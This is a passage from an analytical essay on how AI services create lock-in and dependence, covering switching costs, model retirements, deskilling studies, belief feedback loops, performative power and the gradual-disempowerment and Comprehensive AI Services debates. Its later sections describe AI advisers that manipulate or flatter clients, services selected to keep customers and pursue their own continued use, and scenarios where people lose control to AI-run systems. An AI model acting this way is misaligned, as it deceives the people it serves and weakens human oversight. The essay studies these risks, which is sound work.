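In later work, Liebowitz and Margolis accepted that chance can decide between equally good products, and that people may regret a choice that looked right when they made it. But they found little evidence that markets stay with a product when a better one is known and worth the cost of switching. In such a case, somebody could profit by organising the switch. For example, the maker of the better product could pay the first customers to move.

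One reply is that proof is hard to obtain, because a technology that loses early is never developed enough to show how good it could have become. Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study that concluded a steam-powered car could weigh about as much as a conventional one and cost no more to fuel. This suggests that steam might have competed with petrol, but nobody can know how good steam cars would have become after a century of investment. The economic historian Paul David, who had made the QWERTY story famous, replied that early events can determine an outcome without making it inefficient.

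Liebowitz and Margolis give a good reason not to assume that a dominant AI service is worse than its rivals. But their objection matters less to the question of how much influence the service has, because customers may be unable to do without a service whether or not it is the best available.

### Why customers stay when a rival is better

Even without increasing returns, switching services takes time and money. Suppose a rival legal-drafting service would save a law firm €500 a month, but moving the firm's files and retraining its staff would cost €6,000. The move pays for itself after a year if the rival stays ahead that long. If the rival stays ahead for seven weeks, the median time at the top of Epoch AI's index, the firm would save about €800, less than the cost of moving, so it is better off staying.

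When the best model changes often, customers can have a reason to stay with their current supplier. If a rival is ahead but their supplier will probably catch up soon, they can wait for its next version instead of paying to switch. They have more reason to switch if doing so is cheap, or if the rival has a lasting advantage such as a lower price.

A law firm finds it harder to leave its drafting service as the service stores more of its contracts. After a month there may be only ten, which a clerk could transfer in an hour, but after five years there may be thousands, along with records of which clauses each client rejects. European data-protection law gives people a right to receive, in a common format, the personal data they have provided, but a file of old conversations may not include everything the service has inferred from them.

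Survey data are consistent with lock-in. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, surveyed companies that build with language models for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. In the previous year, 11% had switched suppliers, 66% had upgraded to newer models from the same supplier, and 23% had not changed models.

These figures are more than a year old, and they don't show why customers stayed. Some may have stayed because they were satisfied. A better test would compare new customers with existing ones who have similar needs. If 60% of new customers chose a rival but only 5% of existing customers moved to it, the difficulty or expense of moving would be a likely explanation.

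### Systems built around one service

A company that adopts an AI service often adjusts other systems to fit it. Arthur thought that, in practice, lock-in most often happens this way. People adopt a technology for good reasons, other equipment comes to depend on it, and the technology stays in use after conditions change. His examples include the narrow gauge of British railways and the 1950s programming language FORTRAN.

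However, AI companies regularly force customers to move from one model to another. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5 and o3 to shut down in its standard programming interface (API) on 11 December 2026. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), most customers need to change only the model's name in their code, but some must also change settings that the new models reject. Fine-tuned versions shut down on the same day as their base model, so customers lose those too. The replacement that OpenAI recommends for GPT-5 mini costs $1 per million input tokens instead of $0.25, and $5 per million output tokens instead of $2.

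A customer forced to move like this has to test a new model anyway, so it can also compare suppliers. But staying with OpenAI is often easier because the customer's account, security checks and connections to other software are already in place.

A product can make its suppliers easier to replace, as the coding tool Cursor did by letting developers choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. In August 2026, SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI would stop supplying models to the tool, with a proposed cut-off on 12 November. OpenAI's contract let it cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before and Musk had admitted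 under oath that his company xAI had trained on OpenAI's output.

Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of user traffic. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) reports that he also said Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". Anthropic promised to keep increasing the computing power available for Claude in Cursor.

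According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), developers could adapt by choosing another model, installing OpenAI's own coding extension in the same editor, or paying OpenAI directly and connecting their account. The last option wouldn't have worked for autocomplete, background agents or automations, so people who relied on those features would have had more to rebuild.

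The cut-off never happened. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement on 2 December. SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build that week. OpenAI said that technical progress by the two teams had made the agreement possible, and that the agreement gave stronger protections over how others could use its models and their output.

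The reversal is weak evidence of lock-in to OpenAI, because Cursor's users already sent most of their requests elsewhere. Many may have been more attached to the editor, where they had set up their projects, shortcuts and automations. A tool that lets customers switch easily between models can thus become hard to leave itself.

### Lost skill

People can also lose the ability to work without a service. This makes it hard to stop using AI for a task, though they may still be able to change suppliers. For example, a clinic that has laid off its interpreters can switch translation apps but may be unable to manage without one.

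Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for such an effect in a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that helps doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. The researchers examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

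The doctors may have become less attentive after getting used to help. But the researchers didn't assign examinations to the two periods at random, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop. The study also can't show whether the doctors would recover their earlier performance with practice.

In an experiment reported in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than those who practised without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took without AI. A version of the chatbot that gave hints designed by teachers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

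The design of an AI service affects how dependent its users become. A customer who wants a finished translation today has no reason to prefer an app that teaches the language. Selection by customers could therefore favour services that do the whole job, even if this leaves users less able to do it alone.

Losing some skills does little harm. Few people need to calculate square roots by hand, for example. The loss matters more when people need the skill because the service has failed, or to check whether the service is right. It also becomes harder to reverse once nobody is left to teach the skill. If a tenth of a city's medical interpreters leave the profession each year and nobody replaces them, fewer than half remain after seven years.

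### Personal attachment

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested. Some had built working routines around the older model, and others said they had lost a friend or companion. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

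User protest delayed the withdrawal by about six months but didn't prevent it. The 0.1% figure may understate how attached people had been, because by then OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default and limited GPT-4o to paying users.

Developers could keep using versions of GPT-4o through the API. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists 14 January 2027 as the retirement date for the remaining snapshots, though some of the model's audio versions have later dates. If OpenAI keeps to that date, the main model will have stayed available for 17 months after it was first withdrawn from ChatGPT.

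A similar protest began in November 2026, when OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on 23 December. TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) quotes users who found it better than its successors for writing or for cybersecurity research. OpenAI replied that it generally retires models two generations back, which frees computing power for newer ones. Some of these users may be right that the older model suits their work better, so the complaints may not all express attachment. Posts on social media can't show how many people will cancel their subscriptions.

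Unlike other causes of lock-in, users' attachment to a service is hard for a rival to overcome by copying features or covering the cost of switching. For someone who thinks of a chatbot as a particular companion, a cheaper and more accurate one isn't a substitute. Attachment probably matters more for services that people confide in than for tools such as a clinic's translation software.

### Beliefs that converge through feedback

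People may also adopt the views that AI services repeat, which would be harder to undo than a choice of supplier. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses "lock-in" for a state in which a set of ideas becomes dominant and stays so while alternatives fade. It argues that language models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users, and then learn from users whose beliefs they have already influenced.

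In the mathematical model, one AI adviser and many people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements, reports an overall belief to the AI, and receives the AI's combined estimate. People mistakenly treat this estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own reports. They therefore count the same evidence twice and report the result to the AI, which passes it on again.

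Let N be the total number of participants, including the AI, so there are N − 1 people. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means taking it at face value. The group almost certainly settles on a false belief if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

The left-hand side is the factor that multiplies the weight of repeated evidence each time it goes from the people to the AI and back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the factor is 0.81, so after ten loops an early error has about 12% of its original weight, and the group approaches the truth as new measurements arrive. With both weights at 0.12, the factor is 1.44, and after ten loops the same error has about 38 times its original weight. It grows faster than new measurements can correct it, so everyone becomes confident in an estimate that depends heavily on early noise.

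The threshold may be harder to pass in a large population than it looks, because Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each opinion less as a group grows. The model also assumes away two things: AI systems can gain knowledge from sources other than their users, and people sometimes check facts. It therefore shows how lock-in could happen, but not that current services are past the threshold.

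The researchers also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, they consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had read and summarised all their opinions. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. The average opinion on the legacy of the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, moved from near the middle to around 0.9. But the simulated people were given instructions about how much to trust the authority and saw no new evidence, and real people may not behave as a language model does when it plays them.

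Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a set of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety on these subjects fell over time in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 conversations. The trend also turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, although one of these results depended on the measure used. Among the most active 1% of users, all six estimates pointed to less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

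These results are suggestive at best. The study measured which ideas came up in messages, and people can discuss fewer subjects without changing their minds about any of them. People might also use a new version for different things. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and propose randomised experiments, such as a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers for only some users.

If the feedback is real, switching suppliers might not help much. Many models learn from the same public text, and some learn from one another's output, so a user who moves to a rival could get much the same views. This could happen even if no service had the goal of spreading an opinion.

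### Making it cheaper to leave

The European Union has tried to reduce some of these obstacles through its Data Act, whose rules on switching providers have applied since 12 September 2025. The rules cover cloud services, including software that customers use over the internet, and apply to foreign providers with customers in the EU. An AI service delivered this way will often fall under them, but NORDIA Law's *What Does Cloud Switching Under The Data Act Require Of Providers* (2026) points out that the boundary is still unsettled for some AI services.

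Providers must let customers export their data in a common machine-readable format, remove obstacles to the transfer, and agree an exit plan with them. Monard Law's *How Organisations Can Comply With European Interoperability Rules For Data Sharing* adds that customers should be able to get comparable results from a new provider of the same type of service. Different rules apply to services tailored to one customer. This could matter for AI because heavily customised services may be the hardest to replace.

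Until 12 January 2027, providers may recover costs directly linked to a switch. After that date, they can't charge for the switching work that the law requires, including transferring data out of their systems. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *EU cloud switching fees end in January* that customers will still have to pay for their own migration work, and that providers can still charge for moving data between two services that a customer uses at the same time. Early termination fees also remain legal.

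OVHcloud, a French cloud company that would gain if customers left its larger rivals, welcomes the ban but says it doesn't make leaving simple. In TechRadar's *The EU is banning cloud switching fees*, the company lists the obstacles that remain, including data in proprietary formats, software built around one provider's features, and staff trained on a single system. The law doesn't address lost skill or attachment either. In the law-firm example, if €1,000 of the €6,000 moving cost was a switching fee, abolishing it would cut the time to recover the cost from twelve months to ten.

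Regulators are still working out the details. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, published a draft guide with a 28-question checklist for providers' contracts and took comments until 6 November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says*). Parts of the wider framework may still change, because the EU's member governments agreed a position in October on simplifying the Union's data and privacy rules (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*).

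Before signing a contract, customers can plan to make it easier to leave a service. They can keep copies of their data outside it, send a small share of their work to a second supplier to keep that connection tested, and have staff do some tasks without AI. These measures cost money even while the main service is working well, so a company under pressure to cut costs may skip them.

Public buyers in the Nordic countries have begun to require exit plans when they buy cloud and AI services. NORDIA Law expects this to favor providers that can show customers how to leave. Even in Norway, where the Data Act doesn't yet apply, the government announced a white paper on digital sovereignty in September 2026 and named dependence on a few large foreign providers as a security risk.

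## Whose power is it when no service seeks it?

Norway's government calls dependence on foreign providers a security risk, which assumes that a company can have power over a country without planning to use it. Theorists of power disagree about whether that is possible. The question is harder when the influence comes from a service that can't plan anything.

### Power with and without intention

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *Power* (1938), defined power as the production of intended effects. By this definition, a translation app without goals has no power, however many clinics depend on it, because it intends nothing. The app's maker has power only over the results the maker intended. If the app mistranslates a legal term in a million contracts and this causes some people to lose court cases, nobody has exercised power over those people.

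Russell's definition of power excludes accidental effects. Someone who knocks over a candle can burn down a town, but we wouldn't call that person powerful. The definition works less well when a company profits for years from an effect it never intended.

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes dropped the requirement that power be intentional. For him, A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. One of his examples is Matthew Crenson's study of Gary, Indiana. The town long avoided the issue of air pollution because U.S. Steel was so important there, although the company did little to keep the issue off the agenda.

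Lukes still required that A could have acted differently. A drug company that unknowingly sells a dangerous drug exercises power over its customers if it could have discovered the danger. But cigarette companies didn't exercise this kind of power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. By the same reasoning, the translation app's maker has exercised power over the people who lost their cases if ordinary testing would have revealed the error. (Lukes later decided that his definition was too narrow. He came to treat power as a capacity, which its holder may never use and which can also benefit people.)

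The political theorist Langdon Winner focused even less on individual decisions in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). University of California researchers had developed a mechanical tomato harvester that only large farms could afford. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Winner thought this happened because research and farm profits had reinforced each other in a way that favoured big growers, not because anyone had plotted it. Applying his approach to the translation app would mean examining which languages it handles well, who can get errors corrected, and whose jobs disappear.

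This dispute is partly about what we want to use the word "power" for. Russell's definition is useful for predicting whose plans will succeed, and Lukes's for deciding whom to hold responsible. Neither definition measures how much influence there is.

### Measuring how far a company can change behaviour

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how much a company can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. Let z(u) be what user u does now, and z_f(u) what the same user would do if the company made change f. Performative power is

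P = max over f of [average over u of E(distance between z(u) and z_f(u))],

where E is the expected value, since behaviour is partly random. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, because there may be no single best change.)

Suppose a legal-drafting service suggests that disputes go to court, and its maker considers having it suggest private arbitration instead. We can measure the share of each customer's contracts that require arbitration.

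| Type of customer | Share of customers | Arbitration now | Arbitration after the change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts suggestions | 50% | 10% | 70% | 60 points |
| Edits suggestions | 30% | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Writes own clauses | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

The average difference is 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 36 percentage points, so the maker's performative power over these clauses is at least 36 points. It may be higher, because another change, such as hiding the court option, could have a larger effect.

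We don't need to know what the company wants, or even whether it knows it could do this. *Performative Prediction* (2023) applies the same idea to how much a platform could alter traffic by publishing different forecasts.

Existing experiments can supply a minimum value for this power. In the tool experiment by Faghih and colleagues, for example, GPT-4.1 strongly favoured whichever of two identical tools was listed first, so whoever ordered the list could swap the two and change a tool's use by about 67 points.

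Alternatives limit this power. In a model by Hardt and colleagues, people pay to adapt to a platform's rules, but never more than the extra value they get from the platform compared with their best alternative. If a video platform is worth €300 a month to a creator who could earn €200 elsewhere, the creator will spend at most €100 a month on adapting. The platform's performative power, measured by the cost of the changes it can cause, is then at most €200. The limit is double the creator's budget because the creator may already be spending €100 to adapt in one direction, and new rules could require spending €100 in the opposite direction instead. If the creator could earn €300 elsewhere, the limit would fall to zero.

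In a simple version with two competing firms whose services are perfect substitutes, neither firm has any performative power. This result depends on customers being free to switch, so lock-in weakens it.

Competition also gives less protection when rivals make the same change. If ten drafting services have equal market shares and only one switches to arbitration, the average effect across all customers is 3.6 points. Hardt and colleagues note that colluding firms can add their power together, which here would raise the average effect to 36 points. A shared component could do the same without collusion. If all ten services run on the same model and an update shifts its drafts toward arbitration, customers can't avoid the change by switching to another of the ten.

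### Four possible holders

We can look for the holder of this influence by asking who could use it for their own purposes and who could end it.

The most obvious holder of the power is the service's owner. A company that runs a translation app on its own servers can change how the app translates or switch it off. But clinics that have let their interpreters go will still need translations after the app is switched off, so their dependence remains. If the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can use them, and deleting every copy becomes impossible.

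A goal-free service can't hold power in either sense, because it has no purposes to use its influence for and can't decide to stop. So "The app has power over the clinics" is shorthand, like biologists' talk of what a rat "wants". The statement could become literally true if the service developed an influence-seeking pattern, because the service might then do its work differently to get something in return.

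Sometimes the influence comes from a pattern that many services share. Suppose a dozen drafting services all learned from the same data to treat an unfair lease clause as normal. The owner of one service can't end this, because the other eleven would still accept the clause. But a landlord who notices the pattern can put the clause into every lease. If all twelve services run on one company's model, that company could correct the pattern or exploit it. Until someone notices the pattern, tenants sign worse leases even though nobody is using the influence.

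The power may also have no holder. If ten translation firms used different models with no errors in common, and their customers switched as soon as quality dropped, each firm would have almost no performative power. The clinics still couldn't manage without machine translation as a whole, but no firm could exploit that dependence or end it by closing. Similarly, no farmer or seed company controls the influence of wheat. A government could reduce the clinics' dependence by training interpreters, but this would take years.

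Influence that nobody holds is safer in one respect, since no tyrant can use it, but there is also nobody to negotiate with, sue or vote out.

### Christiano's slow catastrophe

In Part I of *What failure looks like*, before discussing influence-seekers in Part II, Christiano described how people could lose control even if no AI system suddenly turned on them. He started from the fact that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't help Bob work out whether Alice would create the society he wants this way, because no quick result shows whether it has succeeded.

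Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap. For example, a police force may use AI to reduce reported crime. If a town has 100 burglaries and victims report 80% of them, the force records 80. It can reduce the figure to 60 either by preventing 25 burglaries or by making reporting so tiresome that only 60% of victims bother. The measure doesn't distinguish between the two, and the second may be cheaper.

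At first, people notice such failures and improve the measures. As the systems grow more complex, people need AI to find and correct the failures, and they choose that AI by trial and error too. Companies might eventually make their profits by manipulating customers, and shareholders who try to do good with the money might rely on advisers who only make them feel effective. People do get richer for a while, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

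The AI researcher Richard Ngo first read Part I as being about narrow systems without goals. He withdrew this reading after Christiano said, in the comments on Ngo's *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021), that he hadn't intended it. Christiano explained that the systems in both parts understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to achieve goals, and that "trial and error" describes how people choose the systems, not how the systems think.

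They also disagreed about Facebook's newsfeed. Ngo thought it weakly steered society towards political polarisation, even though it wasn't an agent. Christiano compared it to a toaster, which steers the world towards more toast only in a trivial sense. He argued that a better newsfeed wouldn't necessarily polarise people more, because it doesn't choose posts for that effect. He thought A/B testing was much closer to steering, since enough tests would push the world towards whatever result the company selected for.

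Part I is therefore weaker evidence about goal-free services than it first appears. But the point about A/B testing applies to them. A company could test thousands of versions of a goal-free service and keep those that bring customers back, and the testing would steer what people do even if no version did. Whoever sets the test would then largely hold that influence, and could also change the test.

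Ngo also objected that organisations which chase crude measures often fail, as when a firm pursues fast growth and goes bankrupt. Christiano answered that long-term survival and profit can be measured too. Ngo's other objection was that people could replace the systems once they knew how to build better ones. Christiano agreed that people could keep trying, but thought they might not solve the problem in time, or might no longer be able to replace the systems already in use. This reply applies better to systems that resist replacement than to a translator, which can at most be expensive to replace.

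### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) looked for the cause in the structure of a market. His simplest example of a RAAP is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member.

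Critch's more serious example is the "production web". Companies adopt software that automates management, and companies without it fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, too fast for banks and regulators to follow. They sell people cheap goods for years, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do harm. Eventually they use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water.

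He then retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same because competition favours faster production in every version. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea and comments as tkgilbert, explained that roles and market structure predict such outcomes better than individual firms' choices do. He would ask, for instance, whether there are monopolies or unions, and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators.

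If a firm with 5% of a market keeps human managers and loses a tenth of its share each year to automated rivals, it will have about 1.7% after ten years. Its managers may have behaved admirably, but they will have barely changed the market. A rule requiring every firm to keep human managers would remove the firm's disadvantage.

Christiano questioned why firms in the web would act against their shareholders. A firm whose AI did what its owners wanted could automate just as fully and trade just as quickly, then spend its profits on the owners' behalf. This is a good objection if such a firm costs no more to run. But it doesn't cover people who own no shares, or harm that falls on everyone, such as depleted groundwater. The companies in Critch's story also aren't goal-free, because they have opaque objectives of their own left over from training.

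### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most general version of the argument. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to work. AI that replaces human labour and judgement would weaken both that control and that dependence.

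In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore have to attract workers and sell things people want. If AI does most of the work and people earn much less, companies will have less reason to do either.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Suppose citizens' taxes fund 80% of a government's budget. If strikes or emigration cut those taxes by a tenth, the government loses 8% of its budget. If AI companies pay most of the tax and citizens fund only 10% of the budget, the same cut costs the government 1%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which often depend less on their citizens and are less accountable to them. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, while automated forces might not.

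Cultures have depended on people to pass ideas on, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to die with them. An idea that AI systems can repeat to one another can survive even if it destroys the people who believe it. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", the volatile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as an early example. People posted its conversations online, and unrelated models later reproduced the persona after a few lines of prompting.

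Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food or land because AI-run businesses outbid them. Companies and governments could bring about either outcome by following their own incentives, without any AI acting deliberately. Goal-free services would be enough for much of this, provided they could replace people.

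### Can owners and voters still intervene?

Owners could object that shareholders will still control AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that owning the old source of wealth isn't enough to keep power, but the entrepreneurs owned the factories, so owning the new source may still be enough. A stronger reply is that shareholders can only give useful orders if they understand what their companies are doing. Even if they do, most people own few shares and would have little say.

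Voters could also back a government that taxes AI profits and shares out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would make people depend on the state at the same time as the state stopped depending on them. That is a real danger, but oil revenue doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Strong institutions may survive an influx of money like this, which is a reason to strengthen them before it arrives.

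The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers and include feedback that worsens the danger but not feedback that slows it. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811–12, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička adds that the professionals who now fear for their jobs may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

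These examples of resistance do not show that it succeeds. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often brief and that current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading. Strikes also lose force as employers need less labour. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government with advanced surveillance might stop protests before they grow. The writers bargained while studios still needed them, which suggests that workers will get more by acting early.

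Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries that limit AI will fall behind those that don't. How much this matters depends on how much the limits slow growth. If a country's economy shrinks by 1% a year relative to a less careful rival's, it will lose about 18% against the rival's over twenty years, which a rich democracy could probably bear. At 5% a year it would lose about 64%, and its voters might well choose to drop the limits.

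## Does the Comprehensive AI Services framework account for selection?

Drexler discusses selection in many places in his 2019 report. In some, he argues that it will keep AI services focused on their tasks, but in others he warns that it could turn them into agents or reward them for misleading their users. He also describes how services without goals would tend to survive and gain resources.

### Why selection might keep services bounded

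Drexler thinks people expect AI to behave like an organism because every intelligence they have met evolved. He contrasts evolved and engineered systems in a table, which includes these differences:

| | Evolved systems | Engineered systems |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Separate organisms | Systems of components |
| Source of new abilities | Gradual evolution | Research and development |
| Source of new copies | Birth and growth | Downloading a file |
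| How skills pass on | Teaching and imitation | Copying models and their parameters |
| Skills required | Everything needed to live | One particular task |
| Measure of success | Reproductive fitness | "Fitness for purpose" |
| Continuous existence | Necessary | Optional |

Developers will go on copying an AI translator as long as it translates well, whereas a rabbit's line can end if the rabbit fails to find food, avoid foxes or mate.

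However, "fitness for purpose" leaves open whose purpose counts. A slot machine, for example, serves its owner's purpose very well, but the player has a different purpose.

Drexler gives a second reason for reassurance when he discusses AI that designs things. He describes AI systems that create basic tools, others that use those tools to build applications, and the applications themselves. He expects selection to work against activity outside a system's task, because such activity uses computing power. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who summarised the report on LessWrong, compares this to engineers optimising a racing car for speed and a bus for carrying passengers. More optimisation makes each vehicle better at its own job but doesn't turn it into one that can do everything.

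This argument works well against a translator that spends half its time planning to take over other computers, but less well when the off-task activity brings in money. Suppose an accounting service charges €10 a month per customer and costs €4 to run. If 5% of customers leave each month, the average customer stays 20 months and brings in €120 of profit. A new version costs 2% more to run because it does extra computation to predict who is about to leave and what would change their mind, and monthly departures fall to 4%. The average customer now stays 25 months and brings in €148. The extra computation doesn't improve the accounting, but a company that keeps its most profitable version will keep this one.

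Efficiency also does little to limit the influence a service gains by doing its job well. Wheat spread around the world without wasting energy on off-task activity.

The third reassuring argument is that human leaders can keep control of strategy. Drexler expects AI to take over decisions that depend on speed, such as guiding missiles or trading shares, because anyone who waits for a human may lose. He thinks strategic decisions are different because the stakes are higher and there is more time. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders can benefit from its ability and still make the decisions themselves.

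Senior decision-makers can approve fast responses in advance. US nuclear strategy, for example, took decades to develop but allows a swift counterstrike. Drexler therefore expects these decision-makers to keep their authority unless someone more powerful removes them.

Drexler may be right that human leaders would keep the final decision, but they can still lose influence. Suppose a planning service drafts 40 strategies and shows a chief executive the best three. Its maker keeps the versions that clients renew. Clients who saw the suggestion "use a cheaper planning service" sometimes followed it, so versions that suggest it become rare. The chief executive can then choose freely among the three strategies without learning that switching to a cheaper service was an option.

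### Where Drexler sees a problem

Drexler leaves open the possibility that goal-free services will develop goals. He observes that evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler minds, including those of our own ancestors, and writes that the unintended emergence of troublesome agent behaviour in AI systems "must be a real concern".

In a chapter on risks, Drexler argues that there is no sharp line between agents and other systems, or between planning and reactions shaped by blind evolution. Interacting services could therefore start to behave like an agent without anybody intending it. He recommends research on how to design stable and transparent systems, and on what systems with emergent agent-like behaviour would be like. Elsewhere he asks researchers to find out when evolutionary pressures could produce "perverse strategic behavior" in systems that are nominally not agents.

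Drexler explains one such pressure in more detail in his chapter on advice. Training an AI adviser to produce good results in the world gives it an incentive to manipulate its client, because advice achieves nothing if the client ignores it. He proposes training the adviser on how well things would go if the client followed its advice. This measure doesn't depend on how likely the client is to follow the advice, so the adviser gains nothing by being more persuasive.

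Suppose an adviser can offer a business owner one of three plans:

| Plan | Benefit if followed | Chance the owner follows it | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound plan, honestly described | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| An easier plan, with its risks played down | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |
| A plan that flatters the owner's own idea | 3 | 95% | 2.85 |

Drexler's adviser would offer the first plan, and an adviser trained on results would offer the second. But if owners keep paying for advice they like, a company that offers the third plan may attract the most customers.

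Drexler accepts that when developers measure success by demand, the most appealing advice will often be harmful, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. So even if a developer removes the incentive to manipulate from an adviser's training, competition can bring it back. He also warns that AI could become very good at pleasing people it harms, and that the resulting questions of values and policy may be intractable.

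### Tropisms without a will

Drexler comes closest to describing power without a power-seeker when he discusses tropisms. Botanists use this word for tendencies such as a plant's growth towards light. He applies it to the five aims that Bostrom expected intelligent agents to share, and argues that a world full of AI services would tend towards all of them anyway:

- **Survival.** Software avoids being scrapped if it provides something valuable and doesn't disrupt its own operation. Self-driving cars avoid destroying themselves, though missiles are an exception.
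- **Unchanged goals.** Users want a service to keep doing its job, so they protect it from tampering. The same security systems still allow developers to upgrade or replace it.
- **Greater intelligence.** AI helps to produce better AI, mostly through bounded research tasks that are separate from the work of the services people use.
- **Better technology.** Competition improves hardware and software through many loosely connected projects.
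- **More resources.** Services usually obtain resources by offering something worth paying for, though some use theft or fraud.

The first and last of these closely resemble deployment success. People will keep running a translator they value and give it more computers to run on, even though the translator doesn't represent survival or computers as an aim.

Drexler was already thinking about this kind of selection in 1988, when he and the computer scientist Mark Miller wrote an essay comparing biological ecosystems with markets, including possible markets in which programs would trade with one another. An animal can survive by eating its neighbour, but in a market with rules against theft and violence, firms survive mainly by offering something others will accept in exchange. The rules therefore affect what evolution produces, and people can choose better rules.

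This is a good reason to expect more cooperation among AI services than among wild animals. But voluntary exchange protects customers only if they can judge what they are buying and switch to another seller. A clinic that has dismissed its interpreters still pays for its translation app voluntarily, but it might be unable to refuse a price rise.

In his 2019 report, Drexler denies that tropisms amount to a "superintelligent will". Attributing a will to a society full of AI services would be like attributing one to the global economy. That may sometimes be useful, but the economy as a whole doesn't make a plan and carry it out, or look for a new plan when a rule blocks the first.

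He accuses people who blur this distinction of a motte-and-bailey argument, in which they defend the modest claim that economies with advanced AI will tend to gather resources, then rely on the much stronger claim that such economies will scheme and resist control like a rational agent. He also considers it circular to argue that such a system would turn itself into an agent in order to gain resources, since only an agent does things in order to gain resources.

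The circularity objection applies only to a system that chooses to become an agent. The note-taking service described earlier came to represent its own continued use as a goal because its maker kept whichever version lost the fewest customers. Neither the service nor the market chose that result. Drexler says our ancestors also became agents through selection.

An outcome that nobody willed can still be bad. Nobody planned the collapse of the cod fishery off Newfoundland in the early 1990s, but it put tens of thousands of people out of work. Drexler says that AI services bring ample risks, and he doesn't claim that tropisms are harmless. His argument against AI having a single will doesn't imply that people will remain in control.

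### From a list of tendencies to a model

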